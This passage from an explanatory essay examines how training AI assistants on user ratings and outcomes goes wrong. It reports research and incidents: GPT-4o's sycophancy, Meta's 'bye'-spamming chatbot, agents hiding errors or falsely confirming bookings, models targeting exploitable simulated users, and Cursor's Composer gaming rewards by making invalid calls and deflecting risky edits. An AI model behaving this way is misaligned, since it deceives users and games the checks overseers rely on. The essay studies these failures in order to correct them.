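The developer must also avoid subtracting the effect of anything the assistant caused. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a football game. Alice plays badly with children she has never met, but her team wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be excellent. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a simple learning method compares the win with an expected score of 0 and reinforces everything Alice did, including her mistakes. A better method takes Megan's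 skill into account, which raises the expected score to nearly 1, and so gives Alice almost no credit. This is fair because Alice had no effect on Megan's skill. Mesnard and colleagues proved that using such after-the-fact information adds no bias and never makes the estimate of an action's credit noisier, provided the information is independent of the action. For a travel assistant, a storm meets this condition, but a delay doesn't if the assistant recommended an airline that is often late.

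Another way to cancel luck is to compare two choices that face the same luck. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) tested learning methods on a game whose first move leads either to a coin flip for an early reward or to a larger reward that depends on a correct move 98 steps later. Methods that couldn't trace the late reward back to the first move learned to choose the coin flip. With heavy noise added, the paper's method beat all the others because it subtracts an estimate of what a different move would have earned, which cancels the noise the two have in common.

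### Who leaves a rating

A developer has ratings only from people who chose to give them, so it unavoidably controls for the decision to rate. In the hard cases, the careful style should lead by half a star. But if 10 per cent of users who succeed and 30 per cent of those who fail leave a rating, the averages fall to 2.63 for careful answers and 2.31 for quick ones, and the lead shrinks to 0.31.

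Now suppose people who waited for a careful answer are angrier when it fails, so 30 per cent of them leave a rating, compared with only 10 per cent of people whose quick answer failed. The average rating for quick answers goes back up to 2.75, and the careful style ranks second even though it is better.

Cinelli and colleagues show that selection based only on the result being measured can distort the size of an effect but can't create one. So if users decide whether to rate based only on how satisfied they are, a real difference in rated conversations still means that conduct affects satisfaction. This no longer holds if conduct also directly affects the decision to rate. In both situations, this part of the outcome's influence should be removed.

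### The case against counting outcomes

Keeping the path from conduct to outcome means rewarding an assistant for results. Many decision analysts, who study how to choose under uncertainty, would object. They argue that a decision is a bet whose quality depends on the stakes and the odds at the time. Baron and Hershey add that information that arrives only afterwards cannot help advise the decision-maker beforehand. By this standard, an assistant that recommended a ninety-minute connection deserves the same score whether or not a storm arrived.

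*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this, based on 150 attempts by advanced AI agents to forecast 30 questions on the betting site Polymarket. Attempts with reasoning errors, such as overstating the evidence, predicted the right result about as often as attempts without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that you can't detect bad reasoning from results. But 30 questions is a small sample, and the errors they looked for may just seldom affect accuracy.

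They then trained a forecasting model without using outcomes. A second model graded how well the forecaster searched, weighed evidence, reasoned, set its probabilities and kept its notes. Serious faults, such as inventing a fact, set the reward to −1. They measured success by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. On 126 Polymarket questions, the trained model scored 0.147, slightly better than the best of the much larger models they tested (0.153).

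Much of that improvement came from a better note-taking system and training on example forecasts, which had already lowered the original model's score from 0.221 to 0.162. On a second benchmark, however, the grading accounted for nearly all the gain, from 0.192 to 0.151. Grading conduct alone evidently can work, although Chai and colleagues still needed results to find that out.

### The case for counting them

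Baron and Hershey accept that the objection is weaker when the judge knows less than the decision-maker did. Commissions of inquiry examine policies that went badly, and starting with the failures is reasonable when the judge has little else to go on. Baron and Hershey think outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. Training on approval can create a similar problem without any intent to deceive, as with the simulated customers who thanked an agent for work it hadn't done. Checking the company's database would have exposed the failures at once.

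People also learn the odds from outcomes. One missed flight is little evidence of how risky ninety-minute connections are, but a thousand travellers' results show the risk. The objection that outcomes can't improve a decision applies to a single decision, and training uses many similar ones.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a forecasting model on outcomes alone. For each of 5,120 past events, the model saw only news published before a cut-off date and made four separate forecasts. Training favoured forecasts that scored above the average of the four. Because all four concerned the same event, a surprising result affected all their scores, and its effect partly cancelled out when each score was compared with the average. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, and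 the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy halved.

Forecasting suits this approach unusually well for two reasons that don't apply to star ratings: the model can't influence the event, and the scoring formula gives the best expected score to an honest probability.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared learning from final results with learning from a judgement of every step. They proved that using only final results multiplies the data needed by a factor that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of steps. That is reassuring for short tasks, but the factor could be large for an agent that takes hundreds of steps. The proof also assumes that the data cover the relevant behaviour well, which is doubtful when an assistant has rarely tried quick answers on hard requests.

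### Holmström's principle

Economists have a precise rule for deciding which information to use. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who can see a worker's results but not the worker's effort. Results depend on luck too, so paying by results encourages effort but exposes the worker to risk. In the simplest version, where the worker chooses between high and low effort, the best payment *s* for a result *x* satisfies

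$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))}=\lambda+\mu\left[1-\frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

Here *u*′ is the value the worker puts on an extra dollar, which falls as pay rises. *f*<sub>H</sub> and *f*<sub>L</sub> are the probabilities of the result under high and low effort, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay is therefore highest for results that are much more likely under high effort than under low effort. According to Holmström's *informativeness principle*, additional information is worth using if and only if it reveals something about what the worker did that the result doesn't. Noise alone is no reason to discard such information if it is free to collect and use.

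A developer can calculate the same ratio for the careful and quick styles. Success in a hard case is 1.67 times as likely with a careful answer as with a quick one, but only 1.13 times as likely in an easy case. Failure in an easy case is half as likely with a careful answer. So success in a hard case is good evidence of care, failure in an easy case is good evidence against it, and success in an easy case is almost no evidence either way. A developer who ignored difficulty would use the overall success rates, 58 per cent for careful answers and 70 per cent for quick ones, and would wrongly count every success as evidence of a quick answer.

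The principle also implies filtering out shocks that affect everyone. Holmström's example is that farm workers shouldn't be held responsible when a natural disaster destroys their crop. In a similar example from the Nobel committee, related by MIT Sloan, a manager's pay should depend on how her firm's share price does compared with those of similar firms, since the whole market can rise or fall for reasons she doesn't control. For a travel assistant, the natural comparison is with other travellers who flew through the same airport on the same day.

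If locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much the burglar takes, an insurance customer should pay the same amount towards any burglary, however large the loss. Similarly, a missed connection can count against the assistant, but the quality of the airport hotel shouldn't, unless the assistant chose it.

Removing all of an outcome's influence can also remove useful incentives. In *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) warns against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because this would distort their investment decisions. Similarly, a travel assistant can't prevent storms, but it can suggest a longer connection in a stormy month. Discarding every rating from a stormy day would remove the reward for that advice. Subtracting the average rating of everyone who flew that day would preserve the reward, because travellers with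 longer connections would still tend to rate above the average.

### Applying the arguments to AI systems

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield with the idea that a reward model is a kind of contract. The comparison is useful, but luck is a problem for different reasons in employment and in training. In Holmström's theory, a worker who dislikes risk wants compensation for bearing it, while a worker who didn't mind risk could bear all the luck without extra pay. Standard training is closer to the second case, since it maximises the average reward, and developers filter out luck mainly so that training needs less data.

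Holmström and the decision analysts do agree that an employer who can observe effort directly can pay for effort and ignore the result. AI developers come closer to observing effort directly than most employers do, because their logs can contain every word the system received and produced. When a competent judge can tell from the log whether the advice was sound, as with a routine question about flight connections, the developer should grade the conduct and ignore the outcome.

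The log is less useful when the judge can't assess the work or can't see what it changed. A specialised program may look correct and still crash, and a customer-service agent may report a refund that it never made. In these cases the outcome is better evidence, but the developer should find out why a failure happened before counting it. Holmström describes a repairman whose machine can break down because of a part he maintains or a part he doesn't. When the employer can tell which part failed, the best contract pays him more if it was the part he doesn't maintain. A developer can likewise check whether a program crashed because of its own code or because a server went down.

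## What models learn from uncorrected ratings

What a model learns from uncorrected ratings depends on what raters knew about the outcome. People who don't yet know the outcome can only reward an answer for looking good, and training on such ratings has made at least two large chatbots worse in tests or releases with real users. When people know the outcome and blame the assistant for it, training can teach the assistant to avoid the requests most likely to end badly. Cursor found its coding model doing this in live use. Evidence that models learn to single out gullible users comes only from simulations.

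### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for things like correctness, helpfulness, safety and user approval. The April update made several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

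For example, suppose flattery lowers an answer's score on the primary signal by one point and raises its score from thumbs ratings by two. If thumbs ratings carry a tenth of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined score, because −0.9 + 0.2 is negative, but it raises the combined score once they carry more than a third.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. No evaluation measured sycophancy. Expert testers didn't report sycophancy, but some were uneasy about the model's tone and said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the model.

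The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether the training had worked. If users like flattery, the ratings would favour it in both training and testing.

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block releases over problems like this even when A/B tests look good.

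The episode is the best-known failure of training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a deployed product, but it is unclear how much of the damage those ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had sometimes made the problem worse. No one measured what happened to users afterwards. A user whom the model encouraged to send an angry message may well have pressed thumbs up before sending it. Similarly, Claude users who seemed to have adopted a false belief rated their conversations above average.

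### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is easier to interpret because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the reward gave to predicted hearts. They chose hearts partly because new users who left more of them were more likely to be active a week later, but people who already like a product may both leave more hearts and keep using it.

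Han and colleagues first checked whether their reward model could predict hearts. It scored the answers of ten earlier chatbots to the same 10,000 requests. The average scores correlated strongly (0.95, where 1 is perfect) with the changes Meta had seen in how often users gave hearts in live tests of those chatbots. Han and colleagues suggest using the score alongside other checks to screen new models. But nobody had trained those ten chatbots directly to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show what such training would do.

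| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in the live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to adversarial requests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million requests from real users. Hearts are so rare that a 28 per cent rise means only 28 more per 100,000 messages, and the true effect of the lower weight could lie between about 1 and 19 per cent. Helpfulness scores from a reward model trained on expert judgements fell as the weight rose.

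The trained versions were more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions, and said goodbye more often. When one user greeted the assistant, a trained version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear.

In this deployed system's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often give hearts as a goodbye, so the end of a pleasant conversation produces both the word and the heart. Because of this confounding, the reward model learned to reward the word itself.

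The reward model's scores tracked real hearts fairly closely, with its average score rising by 33 per cent between the first version and the last while hearts rose by 28 per cent. But hearts did not measure most of what makes an answer good. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, which is unsurprising if users give hearts before checking the facts.

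### Raters who see only part of what happened

ChatGPT's users could read everything the model wrote to them, but when an agent runs commands or makes bookings, users don't see much of the work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when users can't see everything the model does.

Let *G* be the true value of everything that happened, and let *G*<sub>obs</sub> be the rater's estimate of it from the part they can see. The rater can err in two directions:

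$$E^{+}=\max(0,\;G_{\mathrm{obs}}-G),\qquad E^{-}=\max(0,\;G-G_{\mathrm{obs}})$$

*E*<sup>+</sup> is the amount by which the rater overestimates the result and *E*<sup>−</sup> the amount by which they underestimate it. Averaged over many tasks,

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\mathrm{obs}}]=\mathbb{E}[G]+\mathbb{E}[E^{+}]-\mathbb{E}[E^{-}]$$

Training on the ratings maximises the left-hand side of the equation, while the developer wants to maximise the average of *G*. If the ratings favour one behaviour when another is truly best, the favoured behaviour has a higher average *G*<sub>obs</sub> and a lower average *G* than the best one. It follows from the equation that raters overestimate the favoured behaviour more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. Overjustification is like a student spending a whole meeting describing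 last week's work in detail, which leaves the supervisor better informed but harms the work because there is no time to plan the next step.

The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that raters choose between their estimates according to the Bradley–Terry formula. It also assumes unlimited data, so collecting more ratings wouldn't help.

In one example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install a program that needs them. The rater sees only a log. Installing the drivers always works and is worth 1 point to the user. Installing the program adds 10 points if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts a further *r* points.

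Suppose *r* = 5 and the program has an 80 per cent chance of installing. If the log lists only the drivers, the assistant may have stopped there or hidden a failure. Suppose the rater thinks a hidden failure is 20 per cent likely.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install the program and logs errors | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Tries to install the program and hides errors | 7.0 | 8.6 |
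| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Hiding errors is worse for the user but earns the best rating. A hidden failure is worth −9, but the rater averages over the two explanations and rates it −1, compared with −4 for a visible failure. A hidden failure gets a lower rating than a visible one only if the rater's suspicion exceeds 5/(5 + *r*), which is one half here. Suspicion also lowers the rating for honest behaviour, since an assistant that really did stop after the drivers gets −1 for work worth 1.

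Another example in the paper applies the same logic to luck. The system gets a good or bad start by chance, and can then take a useful step that also reveals which start it had. Suppose a bad start is worth −10, a good start 1 and the useful step 0.9. After a bad start, taking the step brings the total to −9.1, which the rater sees in full. Skipping the step leaves the total at −10, but a rater who thinks the two starts are equally likely will estimate −4.5. Training therefore favours skipping the useful step after a bad start, because this hides the bad luck. Similarly, if users give a travel assistant lower ratings because of storms, it has an incentive not to mention a storm delay.

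These examples are deliberately simple, and the problem depends on raters misjudging the system. A rater who knew exactly how often the assistant hid failures would estimate its average value correctly. Lang and colleagues also gave the learning method information about what the rater could see and how they interpreted it. This produced the best behaviour in three of four toy cases where standard training failed. Doing the same for real users would require knowing what each one believes about the work they can't see.

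### Simulated users and targeted manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed this kind of deception in training (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly retrained a small open model, which its developers had already trained to be safe, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give bad feedback if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had gone through. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying and instead began talking users out of the trip, which is harder to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted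 to visit New York in such weather.

The paper's best-known result comes from therapy-like conversations with simulated users. Most users gave good ratings to sensible advice, but some exploitable users rewarded the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and gave harmful encouragement almost only to them. It could do this because behaving well with most users earned their approval without lowering its ratings from the rest.

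Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. With 2 per cent of users exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Safety examples sometimes improved the scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on the scores would have been falsely reassured.

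Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour, so the general result isn't limited to one small model. Its main weakness is that language models wrote the users' personalities and ratings, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble. The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because only a small minority of real people would need to rate this way for a model to learn harmful behaviour.

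The GPT-4o update, released about six months later, supports part of their warning by confirming that user feedback can push a real product towards flattery. However, OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour and reported no sign that it had learned to pick out vulnerable people. Such targeting has still been shown only in simulation, and an average over all users would be a poor way to look for it.

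### The dispute over misleading answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported a similar effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each computer program. The judges earned more for being right. Both groups assessed a model's output from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

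People approved of the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. They were also worse at spotting the trained models' errors. On tasks that both the original and trained models got wrong, they accepted 47.9 per cent of the trained model's faulty programs, compared with 29.6 per cent of the original's. In the two versions of the reading task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent.

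Wen and colleagues argue that the models learned to be convincing. The trained reading models defended wrong answers more consistently, sometimes with invented statistics. The reward for programs came from just two simple tests per problem, chosen to imitate how people check code. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few simple tests people tried.

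In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge what had looked like the strongest human evidence that RLHF teaches models to mislead. They examined the original study's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. They say the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims.

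They repeated only one experiment, so the others haven't been shown to fail. Still, the 2024 figures shouldn't be used to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Carroll, one of the objectors, also co-led the work on simulated users, so the objection doesn't come from people who think training on feedback is harmless.

Other evidence is consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent, 48 per cent more than before. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured. On political questions, for instance, vague "weasel words" rose by about 9.8 per cent and *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression, by 4.1 per cent. In *RLHS* (2025), models trained on ratings that took later consequences into account outperformed models trained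 on immediate ratings.

### Course evaluations and later learning

Universities have measured the gap between ratings and results more carefully than AI companies have. Students usually rate a course when it ends, before they find out whether it prepared them for the next one.

The economists Scott Carrell and James West studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone taking a course sits the same exam, and later courses are compulsory too, so the researchers could track what students had learned. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course received better evaluations, but those whose students did better in later courses tended to receive worse evaluations. Less experienced professors raised grades more in the first course, while more experienced professors added more to later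 learning.

Michela Braga, Marco Paccagnella and Michele Pellizzari found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where teachers who improved students' later performance received worse evaluations. The weather on the day students filled in the evaluations also affected the ratings. The researchers suggest that students rate how pleasant a course was, and that demanding courses are often less pleasant.

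Because these studies used random assignment, they are stronger evidence about the ratings than anything yet published about chatbots. How far they apply to AI is a matter of judgement. Ratings of a tutoring assistant seem especially likely to be misleading, since an answer that solves the homework may feel more helpful than one that makes the student work it out.

### When users know how things turned out

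Users who wait for the outcome before rating have more evidence, but their ratings also reflect case difficulty and luck. In the invented example, careful answers average lower ratings than quick ones (3.45 stars versus 3.75) only because most of the hard requests get careful answers.

If a reward model learned only those two averages, training would make the assistant answer everything quickly. Its success rate would fall from 64 to 55 per cent, and its average rating from 3.60 to about 3.38. Answering everything carefully instead would have raised the two figures to 70 per cent and 3.75. The developer might blame the optimisation method for the lower ratings when the fault was in the data.

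A real reward model also reads the request, so it may learn that some requests are hard. A test by Han and colleagues seems encouraging. They compared a reward model trained on pairs of answers with one trained on single good-or-bad labels, and the second was only 3 per cent less accurate at predicting which of two answers people preferred.

However, they made the single labels by randomly discarding one answer from each pair, so a hard request was just as likely to get a good label as an easy one. Real thumbs ratings don't have this property. The test therefore shows only that a reward model can learn from single labels when difficulty doesn't affect them.

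### Avoiding the cases that might fail

An assistant can also raise its ratings by choosing which cases count. If the assistant in the example could keep hard requests out of its record, its average would rise from 3.60 to 4.05 without any answer getting better.

Cursor's coding model, Composer, works by calling tools, such as commands that read files. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures would then never count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

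This is one of the clearest published cases of selection into rating by a deployed model. No user had to do anything unusual. A routine data-cleaning step left one kind of failure unpenalized, and the model learned to fail in that way.

Reducing output isn't always evasion, though. After Cursor trained an earlier model, which suggests code as the user types, the model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If people used the editor as before, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly stopped making suggestions that people would have rejected. An acceptance rate alone can't distinguish this from a model that also holds back useful suggestions, so developers need to count accepted suggestions as well.

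Surgeons faced a similar incentive in the early 1990s, when New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations. The states adjusted the rates for how ill each surgeon's patients were, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment misses. When Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein surveyed doctors in Pennsylvania, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59 per cent of the cardiologists who refer patients to them said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

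Edward Hannan and colleagues reported that New York's adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992, which suggested that the policy had worked. But the rate covers only people who had the operation, not those whom surgeons turned away.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided this problem by also following elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery, and comparing the two states with the rest of the country. They found that bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients. Hospitals and patients became better matched, which was a benefit, but overall costs rose and health outcomes worsened, especially for sicker patients. They limited this conclusion to the short run.

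An AI developer can copy their method by counting every request, including those that the assistant declined, deflected or failed to finish. Adjusting ratings for recorded difficulty helps, but an assistant may still learn to avoid cases whose difficulty the developer hasn't recorded.

### Leaving the risk to the user

An assistant can accept a hard request and still avoid responsibility for the result. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code edits it made. It learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written.

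Good programmers also ask questions when instructions are unclear, so each conversation may have looked fine on its own. Jackson and colleagues noticed the problem because they monitored how often the model edited code. They say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't changed the reward. A travel assistant might similarly end every difficult answer with advice to check with the airline, to avoid saying that ninety minutes is enough for a connection the user might miss.

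Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulated tests, because people who are trying to get work done complain when the model fails. Each exploit then works like a bug report. This fits Cursor's two cases, where the model was visibly failing to do the work. The argument is weaker for a false booking confirmation, which users welcome until they get to the airport and find they have no booking. Users also aren't the only check, since Cursor needed its own monitoring to detect the fall in editing.

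### Granting what was asked

One outcome users see immediately is whether the assistant did what they asked. Meta's reward model for heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem. In their tests, unsafe replies still rose from 11.4 per cent to nearly 13 per cent in both versions trained on hearts.

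Some outcomes also look good at first and turn bad later. In another simulation by Williams and colleagues, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. Training made the assistant leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and it shows only what training does when the ratings have this flaw. But it means that asking for ratings after the outcome doesn't help if the rating still comes too early. For example, someone who takes a tight connection on the assistant's advice may be delighted on landing and learn an hour later that their suitcase didn't make it.

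### Raters under strain

These failures all begin with the answer or its result, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the rater's own condition could matter too. Some annotation work exposes people to violent or abusive material for long periods, often with low pay and little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressed raters may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that models would then learn to give such answers to everyone.

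Nobody has yet tested this. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of the effect among people who compare AI answers.

Their calculations do show why a small shift could matter. Suppose raters make a fifth of their comparisons while distressed, and distress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Averaged over all comparisons, the shift is 3 points. If the two answers would otherwise be equally popular, the comforting one now wins 53 per cent of the time, and its reward rises by

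$$\Delta r=\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx 0.12$$

relative to the other answer. Training can magnify this. In theory, fully optimising the reward with a drift penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by *e*<sup>Δ*r*/β</sup>. If β is 0.1, that is a factor of about 3.3.

Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the shift if they all worked under the same conditions. The shift would disappear only if distress raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

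The paper makes five predictions. One is that the excess validation should appear mainly in replies to people who describe loss, loneliness or crisis, and hardly at all in replies to neutral questions. Researchers could check this on public models, but a positive result would be weak evidence, because a company may have made its model comforting on purpose. A more direct prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with the time they spend on distressing material. Testing this requires records of individual raters' work, which companies and their contractors rarely publish.

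## Choosing when to ask users and what to ask them

Developers can avoid some of these problems by choosing when to ask for a rating and how to word the question. Asking early keeps luck from affecting the rating, because users don't yet know how things turned out. Asking later lets them report failures they couldn't have noticed at first. No single moment does both, so the best time to ask depends on the task.

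### Immediate, delayed and simulated outcomes

Users give an immediate rating at the end of the conversation, while they still remember what the assistant said. This rating is easy to collect, and later events, such as a storm, can't affect it. But users have to guess whether the advice will work, and the assistant's words influence that guess.

Users who are asked for a rating later can base it on what happened instead of guessing. For example, someone who made a wasted trip to the airport can report that their booking didn't exist. But luck also affects delayed ratings, and the ratings collected depend on which users bother to answer a message that arrives a week later.

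Developers can also have a model simulate what might happen after a conversation, then show a rater this outcome before they rate the conversation. No user has to experience a bad outcome, such as a missed flight, and developers can get ratings for conversations whose users would never have replied. But the ratings depend on a simulation that may be wrong.

### Why immediate ratings reward false hopes

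Kaiqu Liang and colleagues developed the simulated approach in *RLHS*, which stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation, which in simplified notation are

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

*s* is the state of the world, such as whether a television really has the resolution a shopper needs, and *z* is the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is the benefit she can expect if the world is in state *s* and she acts on what she thinks. The foresight value averages *U* over *b*, her beliefs about the world, while the hindsight value averages it over *P*, the probabilities the simulator assigns to states of the world without access to the conversation.

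The assistant's words change *z*, which affects both values by changing what the shopper buys. This is desirable, since good advice works by improving decisions. But *z* also determines *b*, so if her rating reflects the foresight value, the assistant can raise it by making her believe the television is better than it is. That lie would not raise a rating that reflects the hindsight value, because the simulator determines what the television can do without using the assistant's claims.

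The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, because if it overestimates how many televisions have a feature, it does so whatever the assistant said. But an inaccurate simulator can still do harm by rewarding an assistant that steers people towards products the simulator overrates.

### The shopping task

Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that helped customers choose between three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, some of them marked as unspecified. Customers couldn't see the features and had to ask. Buying a product without the feature the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Any other purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

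In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Models at $1,860 and $1,438 had it, and the listing for a $1,010 model didn't give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed the $1,010 model had 8K, and the customer chose it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model, which scores 1, while the $1,860 model would have scored 0.77.

The training used a larger language model instead of people. It simulated the customers and the outcomes, and judged which of two shops' chatbots had served it better. After training on immediate judgements, a small chatbot had a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' true utility (the average purchase score) was −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight gave a lower rating (0.41) but a much higher utility (0.18). When the small model itself simulated the outcomes, utility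 was 0.12, which supports the claim that the simulator needn't be very accurate.

This training revealed only whether the purchased product met the customer's needs, and one chatbot exploited that. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because the simulated outcome didn't reveal that a cheaper model would also have met their needs. Showing raters the facts about every option would fix this, and Liang and colleagues found that ratings followed true utility more closely when raters had that information.

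### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots, 100 with each. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and decided whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
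| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots' immediate ratings differed by 0.05, only about a third of the standard error of that difference. An A/B test that relied on them would have chosen almost at random between a chatbot that helped people and one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point.

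The participants were real people, but they chose from prepared scenarios in about five minutes and didn't have to live with a bad television. The feedback used in training came from a language model. In a separate check, that model agreed with the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. Ten scenarios are too few to be conclusive, because a model that agreed with the majority only three-quarters of the time would still match it in all ten about once in eighteen attempts.

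A bigger limitation is that luck had little effect on the outcomes. A television either has 8K or it doesn't, so when a purchase disappointed someone, the chatbot's advice was usually to blame and the lower rating was fair. The study shows that hindsight can expose false claims, but it didn't test whether hindsight ratings are fair when good advice can still turn out badly by chance.

Simulation can reduce this problem. In the careful-and-quick example, a careful answer to a hard request succeeds half the time, and a user who sees one outcome gives it either 4.5 stars or 2.0. A simulator can play out the same trip many times and show the rater that about half the attempts succeeded. The rater can then judge the odds instead of one lucky or unlucky result. For this purpose, the simulator has to be accurate, and the developer needs real outcomes to check it against.

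With real outcomes, the developer also has to decide how long to wait. Liang and colleagues proved a limit on how far a comparison of two assistants can be off if it ignores everything after step *N*:

$$\text{error}\le\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

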